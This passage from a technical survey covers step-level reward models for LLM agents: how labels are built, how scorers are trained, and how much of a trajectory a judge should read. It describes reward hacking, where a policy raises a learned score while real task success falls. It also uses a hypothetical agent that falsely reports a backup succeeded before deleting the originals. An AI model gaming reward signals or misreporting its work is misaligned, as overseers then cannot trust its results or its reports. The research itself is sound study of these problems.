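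The method has two other limits. If no rollout succeeds, every label is zero and the scorer can't be trained to recognize useful steps. Choudhury avoided this by first training the policy on example runs, so that it already succeeded in about two thirds of games. The tasks must also be repeatable. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) consider labels from rollouts infeasible for agents that take irreversible actions. A simulator makes repeated runs possible, but the scorer is then trained only on simulated outcomes.

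### Fitting the scorer and updating the policy

The second stage trains the scorer $Q_\phi$ to predict the labels. The loss is soft binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier, except that the label can be any number between 0 and 1. With $y$ for the label and $p$ for the score $Q_\phi(s,a)$, it is

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big].$$

For a label of 0.75, the loss is 0.56 if the score is also 0.75, 0.65 if the score is 0.9, and 0.69 if the score is 0.5. If two nearly identical histories have labels of 1 and 0, the best score for both is 0.5. The network can therefore average over similar histories even where the program found no exact match, and scores late in a task probably depend heavily on this averaging.

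The third stage updates the policy:

$$\pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi}\big[Q_\phi(s,a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(a \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{i-1}(a \mid s)\big].$$

The first term favours actions with high scores. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the previous policy $\pi_{i-1}$. Choudhury optimises this objective with online DPO (direct preference optimisation). For a recorded history, the policy writes two possible next actions, the scorer ranks them, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the other. The histories $\mathcal{D}$ come from the recorded runs, so this stage doesn't need the environment.

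A value score is based on the old policy finishing the task. It can still produce a better policy, because an agent that picks an action better than the old policy's average choice at every step will also do better over the whole task. This guarantee only holds for exact scores, and the scorer was trained only on the old policy's runs, so the penalty keeps each new policy close to the previous one rather than to the model that started the first round.

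### Three rounds on ALFWorld

Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks in which the agent types commands such as "go to shelf 1". The agent had 30 actions per game. These are the results on 134 test games outside the training distribution:

| Rounds of training | Success, policy alone | Success, best-of-16 at each turn | Average actions, policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
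| 0 | 64.9% | 67.9% | 14.9 |
| 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% | 14.0 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% | 12.6 |
| 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% | 12.7 |

Choosing the best of 16 candidate actions at each turn requires the policy to generate about 16 times as much text, but takes no extra actions in the environment. After the first round, best-of-16 added ten points even though it used the same scorer that had just been used to train the policy, so the policy had evidently not yet learned everything it could from the scorer. The gain after the third round was four games out of 134, about the size of the statistical error in either figure, although best-of-16 helped in every row.

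Much larger models did worse on the same test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 76.1% of the games and GPT-4o 65.7%. They had only instructions, while the small model had trained on thousands of games of the same kind.

These were strong results for early 2025, but smaller models have since surpassed them. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 96.88% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a method that also compares rollouts that pass through the same state. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (2026), Fan, Zheng and colleagues score steps without labels from rollouts. They use an off-the-shelf model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, and ask it whether each step made progress. Adding these scores to GRPO raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter agent in unfamiliar rooms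 from 63.7% to 92.9%.

Their agent had up to 50 steps per game, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Choudhury's, and the log given to the question-answering model also includes whether the run succeeded. Still, the scores help where rollout labels are uninformative. On 9 of the 16 tasks, every rollout failed in the first round of training, but the model could separate useful steps, such as opening the fridge and taking the potato, from commands that did nothing.

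### The learned reward rises while success falls

Reward hacking means that a policy raises the learned reward without doing the task better. Choudhury looked for it by training a scorer on 10,000 rollouts, then tracking the average score on validation data and the actual success rate while the policy trained against that scorer. Both rose at first. After about 400 training steps, the success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the average score kept rising.

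Choudhury names two causes. The policy may drift away from the runs used to train the scorer, which then has to score actions unlike any in its training data. Alternatively, the scorer may have been trained on too few rollouts to generalise well.

Both produce errors in the scores, and optimisation favours actions whose scores are too high. Suppose 16 candidate actions all have a true value of 0.70, and the scorer's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the 16 scores will be about 0.88 on average. Choosing that action looks like a large gain but is no better than choosing any other. Training against the scorer makes such choices more likely each time, so the policy learns to produce the kinds of action that the scorer overrates.

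The experiment was meant to isolate the second cause by comparing 10,000 rollouts with 70,000. The published curves show only the scorer with 10,000, so readers can't tell how much the larger set helped. The paper is also unclear about its main results, which it attributes to 10,000 rollouts per round in one place and 70,000 in another. In another run with 10,000 rollouts, a policy that started at 64% dropped to 32% before it recovered, which suggests that a small set makes scores unreliable.

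Choudhury stabilised that run by blending the labels with the progress that each action makes under a reference policy $\mu$, which solves 65% of games by itself:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\, A^\mu(s,a).$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the success rate rose steadily to 82%. But the estimate of $A^\mu$ came from 70,000 runs of the reference policy, so this helps only developers who already have such runs.

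Choudhury also tried to detect reward hacking without measuring success, by training several scorers on different parts of the data. Disagreement between the scorers about the policy's new behaviour could have served as a warning, but their scores all rose together. They had probably learned the same mistakes, since they were all trained on rollouts of the same policy. The success rate is therefore the only reliable check left, and measuring it means running complete tasks, which is slow and expensive in most environments other than text games.

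Retraining is the paper's main remedy. At the end of a round, the new policy runs in the environment, and its rollouts include the actions that the old scorer overrated and what happened after them. If the old scorer gave 0.9 to an action that now leads to success in one run out of ten, the new label is about 0.1, and the next scorer learns to rate the action lower. Retraining also updates what the scores mean, since a better policy can succeed from positions where the old one failed. Liu, Wang and colleagues go further and retrain their scorer at every training step on the current policy's rollouts, which they say keeps the scores calibrated to the agent's behaviour. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, their agent succeeded in 86.5% of tasks, compared with 77.4% for the same algorithm with only the outcome reward. This comparison tests their whole method, so it doesn't isolate the effect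 of retraining more often.

More data doesn't always solve the problem. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained an agent to edit film trailers, using a general language model to score each step. That scorer had not learned from rollouts, so a shortage of them can't explain what happened. After 30 updates, the outcome reward fell while the step scores continued to rise. The agent inspected more footage, reasoned at greater length and called more tools, until 44.1% of its runs hit a limit and stopped, compared with 0.3% for an agent trained only on outcomes. Many of these inspections may have been sensible individually, but there were too many for the agent to finish.

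When Zhao and colleagues reduced the weight of the step scores to zero between updates 20 and 30, the average task score was 0.447, compared with 0.334 when the weight stayed constant and 0.413 with outcomes alone. Step scores seem to have been useful early on, when they led the agent to look at the footage, and harmful later.

Another defence against reward hacking is to keep some true outcomes in the reward. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a paper on mathematics, does this for 10% of the training data, following earlier work which argued that reward hacking is inevitable with learned step rewards alone. In two of the paper's settings, reward hacking set in so quickly that no model was left to evaluate. In Choudhury's third stage, the policy trains only on the scorer's ratings, and true outcomes are not used again until the next round.

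### Learning from demonstrations

AgentPRM requires a program that checks whether a task succeeded. Choudhury's second method, InversePRM, replaces that program with demonstrations by an expert, which can be a person or another agent. InversePRM is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the expert's actions.

The method uses an identity that holds for any value function. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the policy would choose $a'$ in the next state $s'$, then the reward for that single step is

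$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

So a network that outputs $Q$ also defines a reward for every step. InversePRM trains the network as a classifier on this difference. It should be high for steps from the demonstrations and low for steps from the agent's own runs. Writing $d$ for $Q_\phi(s,a) - \gamma Q_\phi(s',a')$ and $\sigma$ for the function that squeezes a number to between 0 and 1, the classifier minimises

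$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log \sigma(d)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\log(1-\sigma(d))].$$

If the scores are 2 for the current action and 1 for the next, with no discounting, $d$ is 1 and the step has a 73% probability of counting as an expert's. Adding up these one-step rewards gives back $Q$, so $Q$ estimates how expert-like the run will be from this action onwards. The policy then trains on $Q$ exactly as in AgentPRM.

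The expert, a model with 8 billion parameters that solved 91.0% of the games, supplied 10,000 demonstrations. InversePRM reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two. A policy that only imitated the same demonstrations reached 63.4%. According to Choudhury, an imitator has no examples of what to do once it strays from the expert's path, whereas InversePRM trains on the agent's own runs, including its mistakes.

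InversePRM learned much faster than AgentPRM, which scored 73.9% after one round with 70,000 rollouts. After two rounds, AgentPRM reached 85.8%, and the two methods' scores differed by only one game.

Part of the early lead may also come from having expert data, however it is used. In another experiment, Choudhury kept the ordinary AgentPRM scorer and changed only the histories used to train the policy, taking half of them from the expert's runs. Success after the first round rose from 73.9% to 82%, almost the same as InversePRM. Adding prompt instructions to hypothesise where the object might be and to explore different strategies worked even better, at 84%. Training then used the original prompt, so the agent didn't depend on the added instructions. The scorer apparently already gave better actions higher scores, but the policy rarely generated any.

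### Absolute and relative scores

AgentPRM predicts an absolute value, but Choudhury only uses it to compare actions from the same history. Ranking those actions by value or by progress gives the same order, because progress subtracts the same $V(s)$ from every candidate's value. For example, if three candidates have values of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60 and the policy's average, $V(s)$, is 0.70, their progress is +0.10, +0.05 and −0.10.

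The choice could still affect how easily a network learns. It may be hard to say how likely success is after opening a drawer, and much easier to say that opening the drawer is better than going back to the sink. Choudhury tested this by training a scorer on pairs of actions from the same history, where action $a_1$ had a clearly higher label than $a_2$. The loss is that of a Bradley-Terry model, the standard model for learning from comparisons:

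$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(Q_\phi(s,a_1) - Q_\phi(s,a_2)\big)\big].$$

Policies trained with the two kinds of scorer performed about equally well. This doesn't settle which is better, because the relative scorer had far less data. It can only learn from histories that occurred in several rollouts and were followed by different actions, and there were few of these.

Oh and colleagues obtain relative scores without training a scorer or collecting pairs. They start from a known result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If training has found the best possible policy $\pi^*$, starting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then

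$$A^*(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

An action whose probability rose from 0.10 to 0.30 gets a score of $\beta \log 3$, or about $1.1\beta$. Like other progress scores, this score can be used to compare steps from different points in a task. On four agent benchmarks, using the method to pick the best of eight complete runs raised one model's average success rate from 54.7% for a random pick to 62.1%, and a smaller model's from 33.1% to 38.8%. The method also beat Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM on a task that their scorer had been specially trained for.

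The formula is exact only if training was perfect, which nobody can check for a released model. It also requires the probabilities from before and after training. Developers often publish both for open models, but the method can't be used with only a record of an agent's actions.

### The second AgentPRM

Xi and colleagues changed both the labels and the loss. Their scorer $M$ learns to match the label for each step and also the difference between the labels of consecutive steps:

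$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_t - \hat Q_t\big)^2 + \beta\,\big[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat Q_t - \hat Q_{t-1})\big]^2.$$

The first term penalises errors in value, and the second penalises errors in progress. Suppose the labels of two steps are 0.5 and 0.7. Scores of 0.6 and 0.8 are both too high by 0.1, but the progress between them is right, so the second term is zero. Scores of 0.6 and 0.6 are also each off by 0.1, but they show no progress, so the second term penalises them.

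For the labels, Xi and colleagues use temporal difference learning, in which the scorer's own later predictions help to label earlier steps. Before the last step, the surprise at step $t$ is $\delta_t = \gamma M_t - M_{t-1}$, the change from one score to the next. At the last step, the actual outcome takes the place of the prediction. The label adds up the surprises from step $t$ onwards, with less weight on later ones:

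$$\hat Q_t = M_{t-1} + \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}.$$

For example, a successful run might have three steps, with scores of 0.5 and 0.6 for the first two. With no discounting, the surprises at the second and third steps are 0.1 and 0.4. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the value in the paper, the label for the second step is $0.5 + 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.98$. The label would be 1, the outcome of the run, if $\lambda$ were 1, and 0.6, the scorer's existing prediction, if $\lambda$ were 0.

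The setting of 0.95 keeps labels close to the outcome in short runs. The outcome makes up 77% of the first step's label in a run of 6 steps, the longest possible in the paper's version of WebShop, and 38% in a run of 20 steps. The rest of the label comes from the scorer's own predictions.

These labels need no matching histories and no extra runs from the middle of a task. Xi and colleagues compared them with a common alternative that launches 16 new rollouts from every step. The alternative used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions. It also did slightly worse on WebShop, scoring 72.0% against 74.0% for these labels when the scorers picked from 64 runs. But it used rollouts crudely, labelling a step 1 if any of the 16 succeeded. A step from which the policy succeeds only 10% of the time would be labelled 1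 in 81% of cases. Averaging the rollouts, as Choudhury does, avoids this problem, but neither paper compares the two methods.

Xi and colleagues use best-of-N on complete runs, sampling N runs and choosing the one whose last step scores highest. Results improved with N when they used their scorer, but levelled off or got worse with scorers that predicted only the outcome or only value. They report that their scorer reduced computation by more than a factor of eight, averaged over three tasks. Because a value score at the last step evaluates a finished run, this experiment provides little evidence about the scores of earlier steps.

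The beam search results are better evidence on that point. The search kept eight partial runs and tried eight actions in each. These figures are for a policy with 3 billion parameters. TextCraft is a game about making items from recipes. The BabyAI column gives the average reward instead of the success rate.

| Scorer | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
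| Value only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Value and progress | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The gains on WebShop and TextCraft are large, even allowing for the noise in test sets of about 100 tasks. The value-only scorer was trained on outcomes copied to every step, so the labels account for some of the difference between it and the full method. Removing the progress term from the full method also lowered its results, which suggests that the labels and the progress term both helped. However, beam search requires copying the environment in the middle of a task, which is possible with a simulated shop but not a real one.

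Xi and colleagues also used the scorer to train policies on BabyAI and TextCraft, and training was more stable than with the other scorers. The reward for each run was only the score of its final step. This avoids the loopholes created by adding step scores together, but the results don't show whether the scores of earlier steps would make good rewards.

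## How much of the trajectory the judge should see

Both AgentPRM scorers read the prefix, from the start of the task up to the action they judge. A scorer used only for training could read the later steps as well. It could also read less, which takes less compute and removes old material that may make its scores worse.

### Two contexts and two questions

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu and colleagues tested whether it helps a judge to read more of the trajectory. Their judges are decision models, pretrained models that answer a question about a text with a probability or a choice from a list instead of a written reply. These models were not trained on labelled traces of the task, unlike the scorers of Choudhury and of Xi and colleagues, so the experiments change only what the judge reads and which question it answers. Most of the results come from JEV, a closed decision model, but the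 study also covers two other decision models and three set-ups of general language models.

The context is either the prefix, without the observation that the action brings back, or the whole trajectory in hindsight. In both cases, the judge reads the observations and actions but not the agent's reasoning, the reward or any label for success. The question is about either value or progress:

- The *value question* is how likely the agent is to complete the task in its remaining steps if it takes this action and the same policy then carries on. This is $Q^\pi(s,a)$ in words.
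- The *progress question* is whether the action made a useful contribution towards the goal. The instructions add that a later failure doesn't erase earlier progress, and that a later success doesn't make an unnecessary detour useful.

The progress question differs slightly from the advantage. If a policy always makes the same useful move in some situation, that move has zero advantage because it is no better than the policy's average choice, but the right answer to the progress question is still yes.

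### A mug put away too early

One of the recorded runs in ALFWorld shows what later steps can add. The task is to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent puts the mug away cold, takes it out again, heats it and puts it back. These are JEV's answers to the progress question:

| Step | Action | Prefix | Plus the immediate observation | Whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
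| 2 | Look again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 3 | Go to the coffee machine | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 4 | Take the mug | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 5 | Go to the cabinet | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 6 | Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 7 | Take the mug back | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| 10 | Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
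| 11 | Go to the cabinet | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 12 | Put the mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With only the prefix, the premature placement has the third-highest score of the twelve actions, and opening the microwave has the lowest. Adding the immediate observation makes this worse, because it confirms that the mug is now in the cabinet, as the task requires. The score for opening the microwave rises to 0.66 once the context includes the heating. With the whole trajectory, opening the microwave ranks fourth and the premature placement seventh.

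The judge doesn't need to see later steps to score some actions. The second look scores about 0.25 in every context, because the prefix already shows that the agent has just seen the same thing. Seeing the whole trajectory also doesn't correct all of the judge's mistakes. It still scores the premature placement, which the agent had to undo, higher than the walk to the microwave.

JEV makes the same mistake when it chooses the actions itself. Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which the agent stands at the destination with an object that it still has to clean, heat or cool. JEV gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down at once and only 14.6% to the steps that had to come first. When they removed the placement from the goal, so that the task was just to heat a mug, JEV gave the required steps 77.6%. It can evidently identify the steps for heating a mug, but it favors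 the nearer subgoal when the task also includes placing the object.

In runs that went on to succeed from these situations, JEV's average score for the first action rose from 0.41 with the prefix to 0.59 with the whole trajectory, and the other five models' scores rose too. The scores may have risen simply because a judge that can tell a run ended well raises the scores of all its actions.

A uniform rise in scores wouldn't change how the actions in a run rank against each other, so the rankings are better evidence. Across 167 trajectories with 2,849 actions, adding the immediate observation moved an action an average of 1.95 positions from its place in the prefix ranking, and showing the full trajectory moved it 3.30. A trajectory had about 17 actions on average, and shuffling 17 actions at random would move each by about 5.6 positions. The later steps therefore changed the order a lot,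 although much of the original ranking survived. These figures don't show whether the new rankings were more accurate.

### Why value scores flatten in hindsight

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on 462 other ALFWorld trajectories in which the game's records show what each action did. They labelled an action a milestone if it achieved a subgoal, and a no-op if it changed nothing and revealed nothing new. JEV read the whole trajectory each time, and only the question differed. The last column compares actions within the same trajectory.

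| Question | Milestones | Other actions | No-ops | Gap between milestones and no-ops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.577 | 0.05 |
| Progress | 0.659 | 0.440 | 0.298 | 0.36 |

The value question separates useful from useless actions so poorly because the judge already knows how the run ended. With the prefix, it has to estimate

$$P(\text{success} \mid H_t, a_t),$$

which changes from step to step as the history $H_t$ grows. With the whole trajectory $\tau$, the estimate becomes

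$$P(\text{success} \mid \tau),$$

which is the same for every step. In the run of the backup task that destroys the reports, each action would get a low score, including a sensible check of which drives are connected. Subtracting consecutive value scores to get progress, as Xi and colleagues do, wouldn't help, because the difference between two equal numbers is zero.

The value question is about all the ways the policy might continue, and the recorded ending is only one of them. An ideal judge would treat that ending as a single sample and could still score actions differently. JEV's small gap suggests that its scores mostly reflect the recorded ending.

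The progress question also produced better rankings of actions. If a trajectory had five milestones, for example, the researchers checked how many of them were among the five highest-scoring actions. With the progress question, the top-ranked actions included 8 to 16 percentage points more of the milestones than with the value question, depending on how many the trajectory had. Even the most accurate of the six judges at this task, an open model named Decider v1.2, missed 36.5% of the milestones.

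### What a policy learns from each judge

Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train a small policy, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. JEV scored every action after the rollouts had ended, and the score $s_{i,t}$ of step $t$ in rollout $i$ changed that step's advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = A^{\text{out}}_{i,t} + 0.5\,(s_{i,t} - \bar s).$$

Here $A^{\text{out}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage from the outcome reward, and $\bar s$ is the average score of all actions in the group of rollouts. These are the success rates after training, in percent:

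| Scores added to the outcome reward | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| Prefix, value | 79.0 | 67.7 |
| Prefix, progress | 78.3 | 66.6 |
| Hindsight, value | 69.3 | 68.3 |
| Hindsight, progress | 82.9 | 71.4 |

The combination that judged actions best also trained the best policy in both environments. On the ALFWorld tasks that involve cleaning, heating or cooling an object first, this policy succeeded 86.8% of the time, at least 6.9 points more than the policies trained with other combinations. When JEV chooses the actions itself, it completes only 14.7% of these tasks and 42.9% of all tasks. It is still useful as a judge because it can see an action's consequences instead of having to predict them.

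Value scores assigned in hindsight gave a low result on ALFWorld, which is consistent with the flattening. Suppose four of eight equally long rollouts succeed, and the judge gives every action 0.9 in the successes and 0.1 in the failures. The average is 0.5, so the scores add 0.2 to each action in a success and subtract 0.2 from each action in a failure. The outcome advantages change from +1 and −1 to +1.2 and −1.2, but every action in a run still gets the same credit.

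The WebShop results fit this explanation less well. Value scores in hindsight did slightly better there than either kind of prefix score, and 11.5 points better than the outcome reward alone, even though they should mostly repeat that reward. Small differences in set-up may account for part of the 11.5-point gain, because the results for the outcome reward alone come from an earlier paper by other researchers. Those differences wouldn't affect the comparison between the four kinds of score.

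With only the prefix, the choice of question made almost no difference. This is plausible, because the judge has to guess the future to answer either question. The advantage of hindsight over the prefix is also less certain than the table suggests. On ALFWorld, the best hindsight policy beat the best prefix policy by 3.9 points, but each policy's success rate varied by about 3 points between evaluations. Those evaluations retested the same trained policy, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. On WebShop, the gap was 3.7 points, but the results varied by less than a point.

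Progress scores assigned in hindsight also helped a larger policy with 7 billion parameters, which reached 83.8% on ALFWorld and 73.6% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for the outcome reward alone. JEV's scores cost $22 to $30 per training run, so price is not much of an obstacle.

The bigger limitation is that both environments are text games, with at most 30 actions per run in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. A judge can easily read such a run in full, and little in it distracts from the action being scored. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the method works for software engineering and other long tasks.

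A judge with hindsight can also reward luck. Suppose the agent in the backup task deletes the originals without checking the copy, and the copy happens to be complete. A judge that reads the whole run sees that the files are safe and may give the deletion full credit, although the agent took a serious risk. The household games contain few risks of this kind, so the training results provide little evidence about the problem.

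A judge used for selection or intervention can see only the prefix, and JEV's scores for the mug show how this can lead to errors. A filter that blocked low-scoring actions would have let the agent put the cold mug away and then stopped it from opening the microwave.

### Passing later evidence back

In a failed run, the later steps can also mislead a scorer. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this problem downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, where they try to find the step that caused the failure. For example, an agent passes a plausible but wrong argument to a tool, then gets a series of errors and retries several times. The retries look much worse than the original mistake, so a scorer that judges each step separately tends to pick one of them as the cause.

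Their method, SOAP, uses hindsight without giving the later text to the scorer. It first computes an error score $S_i$ for each step from the hidden states of an open language model that has read only the trajectory up to the end of that step. It then raises the scores of earlier steps on which suspicious later steps depend:

$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma B_i.$$

$B_i$ is an average of the later steps' error scores, weighted by the model's attention to step $i$ when it processes each of them. Suppose the original error scores 0.6, and the only later step that depends on it is the final retry, which scores 0.9. With $\gamma$ at 0.6, the original error's score rises to $0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 1.14$. The final retry stays at 0.9 because no steps follow it, so SOAP now identifies the original error as the step at fault.

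On one set of failed runs with at most ten steps each, SOAP picked the right step in 47.6% of runs with this correction and 39.2% without it. On four other sets, the correction added between 0.4 and 2.3 points. Averaging the later scores without the attention weights gave 40.2% on the first set, so most of the gain there depends on using the weights to identify which earlier step a later one relied on.

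### When the run doesn't fit

A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. Coding runs often exceed a small scorer's window because agents open long files and print test results. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of window size on a scorer that reads whole runs, rather than single steps, and estimates whether each run fixed a software issue. The agent attempted each of 500 issues 32 times, and the scorer picked one attempt per issue.

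| Window (tokens) | Runs that fit | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

Expanding the scorer's context window from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens added 7 points. But the scorer gave no score to runs that exceeded its window. At 32,000 tokens, it could score an average of only four out of 32 attempts, and its choices were hardly better than a single attempt without selection, which solved 67.0% of the issues.

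Most of the gain therefore comes from runs that previously couldn't be scored. A larger window adds no evidence about a run that already fits into 32,000 tokens. By 128,000 tokens, nearly every run fitted and the scorer had gained 5.6 of the 7 points. The last 1.4 points amount to seven issues, but only about 80 of the 16,000 runs were still too long at 128,000 tokens, so some of this last gain may be noise.

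The experiment shows that a scorer should be able to score every candidate, but not that early steps help in judging later ones. Testing that would require scoring the same runs with different amounts of history, as in a comparison of the last eight steps with the full prefix for coding agents. The larger window is at least feasible, since Shum and colleagues estimate that it needs only about twice the graphics memory of a 32,000-token window.

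The usual alternative to a larger window is to cut the history. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues set a budget of 8,192 tokens for the task description, the earlier steps and the step being scored. When the input is too long, they remove the oldest steps one at a time until it fits, but they always keep the task description and the scored step. Keeping both is a sensible minimum, because a scorer needs the task to determine what the action was for.

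The rule is based on the assumption that old steps matter least, which isn't always true. In the backup task, it could keep the delete command but remove a failed copy from 40 steps earlier. SOAP's correction has the same limitation, since it can't assign blame from a later step to one that was outside the later step's context.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also varied the limit on how many earlier steps can receive blame from a later step, starting with the one the later step attends to most. On the set of short runs, a limit of one was best, with 47.6% accuracy compared with 40.2% with no limit. On another set, where runs average about 20 steps, accuracy was 28.7% with a limit of one and 35.7% with a limit of five. A limit chosen on one kind of run may therefore be wrong for another.

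### When more history hurts

*PRInTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) more directly tests how history length affects a scorer that judges single steps. Its 4-billion-parameter model helps an agent search the web. At each step, the agent proposes four possible next steps, and the model picks the one with the highest progress score, which estimates how much a step will raise the chance of a correct answer.

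Each tool response can add pages of text, most of it irrelevant to the next decision, so Lee and colleagues also trained PRInTS to keep a running summary. After every step, it writes a new summary from the question, the old summary, the latest tool response and the step itself, which keeps its input short however long the search goes on. They compared this summary with raw history on FRAMES, whose questions require finding and combining facts, and on the two easier levels of GAIA, a test for general assistants. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

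| History given to the scorer | FRAMES | GAIA level 1 | GAIA level 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 56.3 | 44.5 | 25.7 | 42.2 |
| Last two steps | 61.0 | 44.5 | 26.9 | 44.1 |
| Last four steps | 57.0 | 37.6 | 25.0 | 39.9 |
| Full history | 55.7 | 38.5 | 24.4 | 39.5 |
| Running summary | 58.7 | 49.6 | 33.3 | 47.2 |

The full history did worst on average, though it still beat the agent without a scorer, which averaged 36.0. Two steps of raw history did better than four. Bollig and colleagues saw a similar problem when they gave a small transformer longer windows than it needed. The scorer here is a pretrained language model, so the problem isn't limited to small networks.

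The summary's lead on average is less secure than it looks because it comes entirely from GAIA, where the test had only 103 questions across all three levels. On FRAMES, which had 300 questions, the last two steps did better than the summary. PRInTS also learned to score steps from summaries, so the unfamiliar raw history may have been at a disadvantage.

The quality of the summary also matters. When a separate 32-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries for a scorer trained only to score, the average fell to 42.9, below the result for the last two steps of raw text. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to summarise helps a model find what matters for scoring. A running summary, like an LSTM's memory, has to keep a fact before it is clear whether it will matter. If one summary leaves out the failed copy, later summaries cannot recover it.

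### Which parts of the history to keep

When an agent operates a computer through its screen, its history includes screenshots as well as text. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested which of the two matters more when a model judges whether a whole run succeeded. The judges normally receive the agent's reasoning and actions for every step, plus the last five screenshots.

Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen changed each judge's accuracy by only two or three points, with no consistent trend. Removing the text of the reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and reversed 22.7% of the verdicts. By comparison, running the same judge twice on the same input, with some randomness in its output, reversed 6% to 9%. Most of the useful text was in the actions, since removing the reasoning alone lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points.

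This suggests a simple way to shorten a computer-use agent's history by keeping the text of all its actions and dropping the old screenshots. However, the evidence comes from verdicts on whole runs, and a step scorer may need an old screenshot to tell whether a click hit the right button.

Text also has the disadvantage that the agent wrote it. Every judge that Sun and colleagues tested erred most often by accepting an unfinished task as a success, which they attribute to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account. Failed runs that end with a confident claim of success are especially hard for the judges to catch. Liu and colleagues' judges avoided one source of this problem because they never read the agent's reasoning.

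Research on the agents' own context suggests the same. *OpenWebRL* (2026) reports that a web agent benefits from its past reasoning, but that screenshots before the latest one add little and can hurt performance. *HiconAgent* (2025) gave an agent zero, one or two previous steps and compared the average reward over eight attempts at each setting. The best history length varied from step to step, and for some steps a longer history lowered the reward. A scorer with a fixed window probably faces a similar compromise, although JEV's results show that judging an action is a different task from choosing one.

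## Testing step scores against human labels

Liu and colleagues could check their judges because a household game records what every action did. Most agent tasks leave no such record, so researchers ask people to label the steps of finished runs and measure how often a judge gives the same labels. Fan and colleagues built AgentProcessBench for this purpose, with 1,000 trajectories and 8,509 labelled steps. The trajectories come from five models, ranging from a small open one to GPT-5, which each attempted the same 200 tasks. The tasks are split equally among HotpotQA, GAIA, BFCL and τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a customer under a company's policies.

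### Labels that carry an error forward

A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, which includes noticing and repairing an earlier mistake. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but changes little, such as opening a valid link that returns an error. It gets −1 if it is wrong or counterproductive, such as when the agent misreads a tool's output, invents evidence, breaks a policy, or repeats a failed action without changing anything. The 0 label allows an agent to explore without being marked wrong. For example, the agent in Qiu and colleagues' study that guessed the name of a data column would probably get 0 for the first guess, and −1 only if it kept trying the same name.

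Every later step that depends on a mistake also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to a part of the task it doesn't affect. This stops an agent from earning credit for competent work based on a false premise, and it gives annotators a common rule for labeling the steps after an error.

The backup task becomes a hard case for the rule if the user also wants a calendar reminder for the next backup. The labels below are one reading of the definitions.

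| Step | Judged alone | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tries to copy the reports, but the drive is full | 0 | 0 |
| 2. States that the copy succeeded and deletes the originals | −1 | −1 |
| 3. Empties the trash to clear the reports off the laptop | +1 | −1 |
| 4. Adds the calendar reminder | +1 | +1 |
| 5. Checks the drive and tells the user that the reports are gone | +1 | Unclear |

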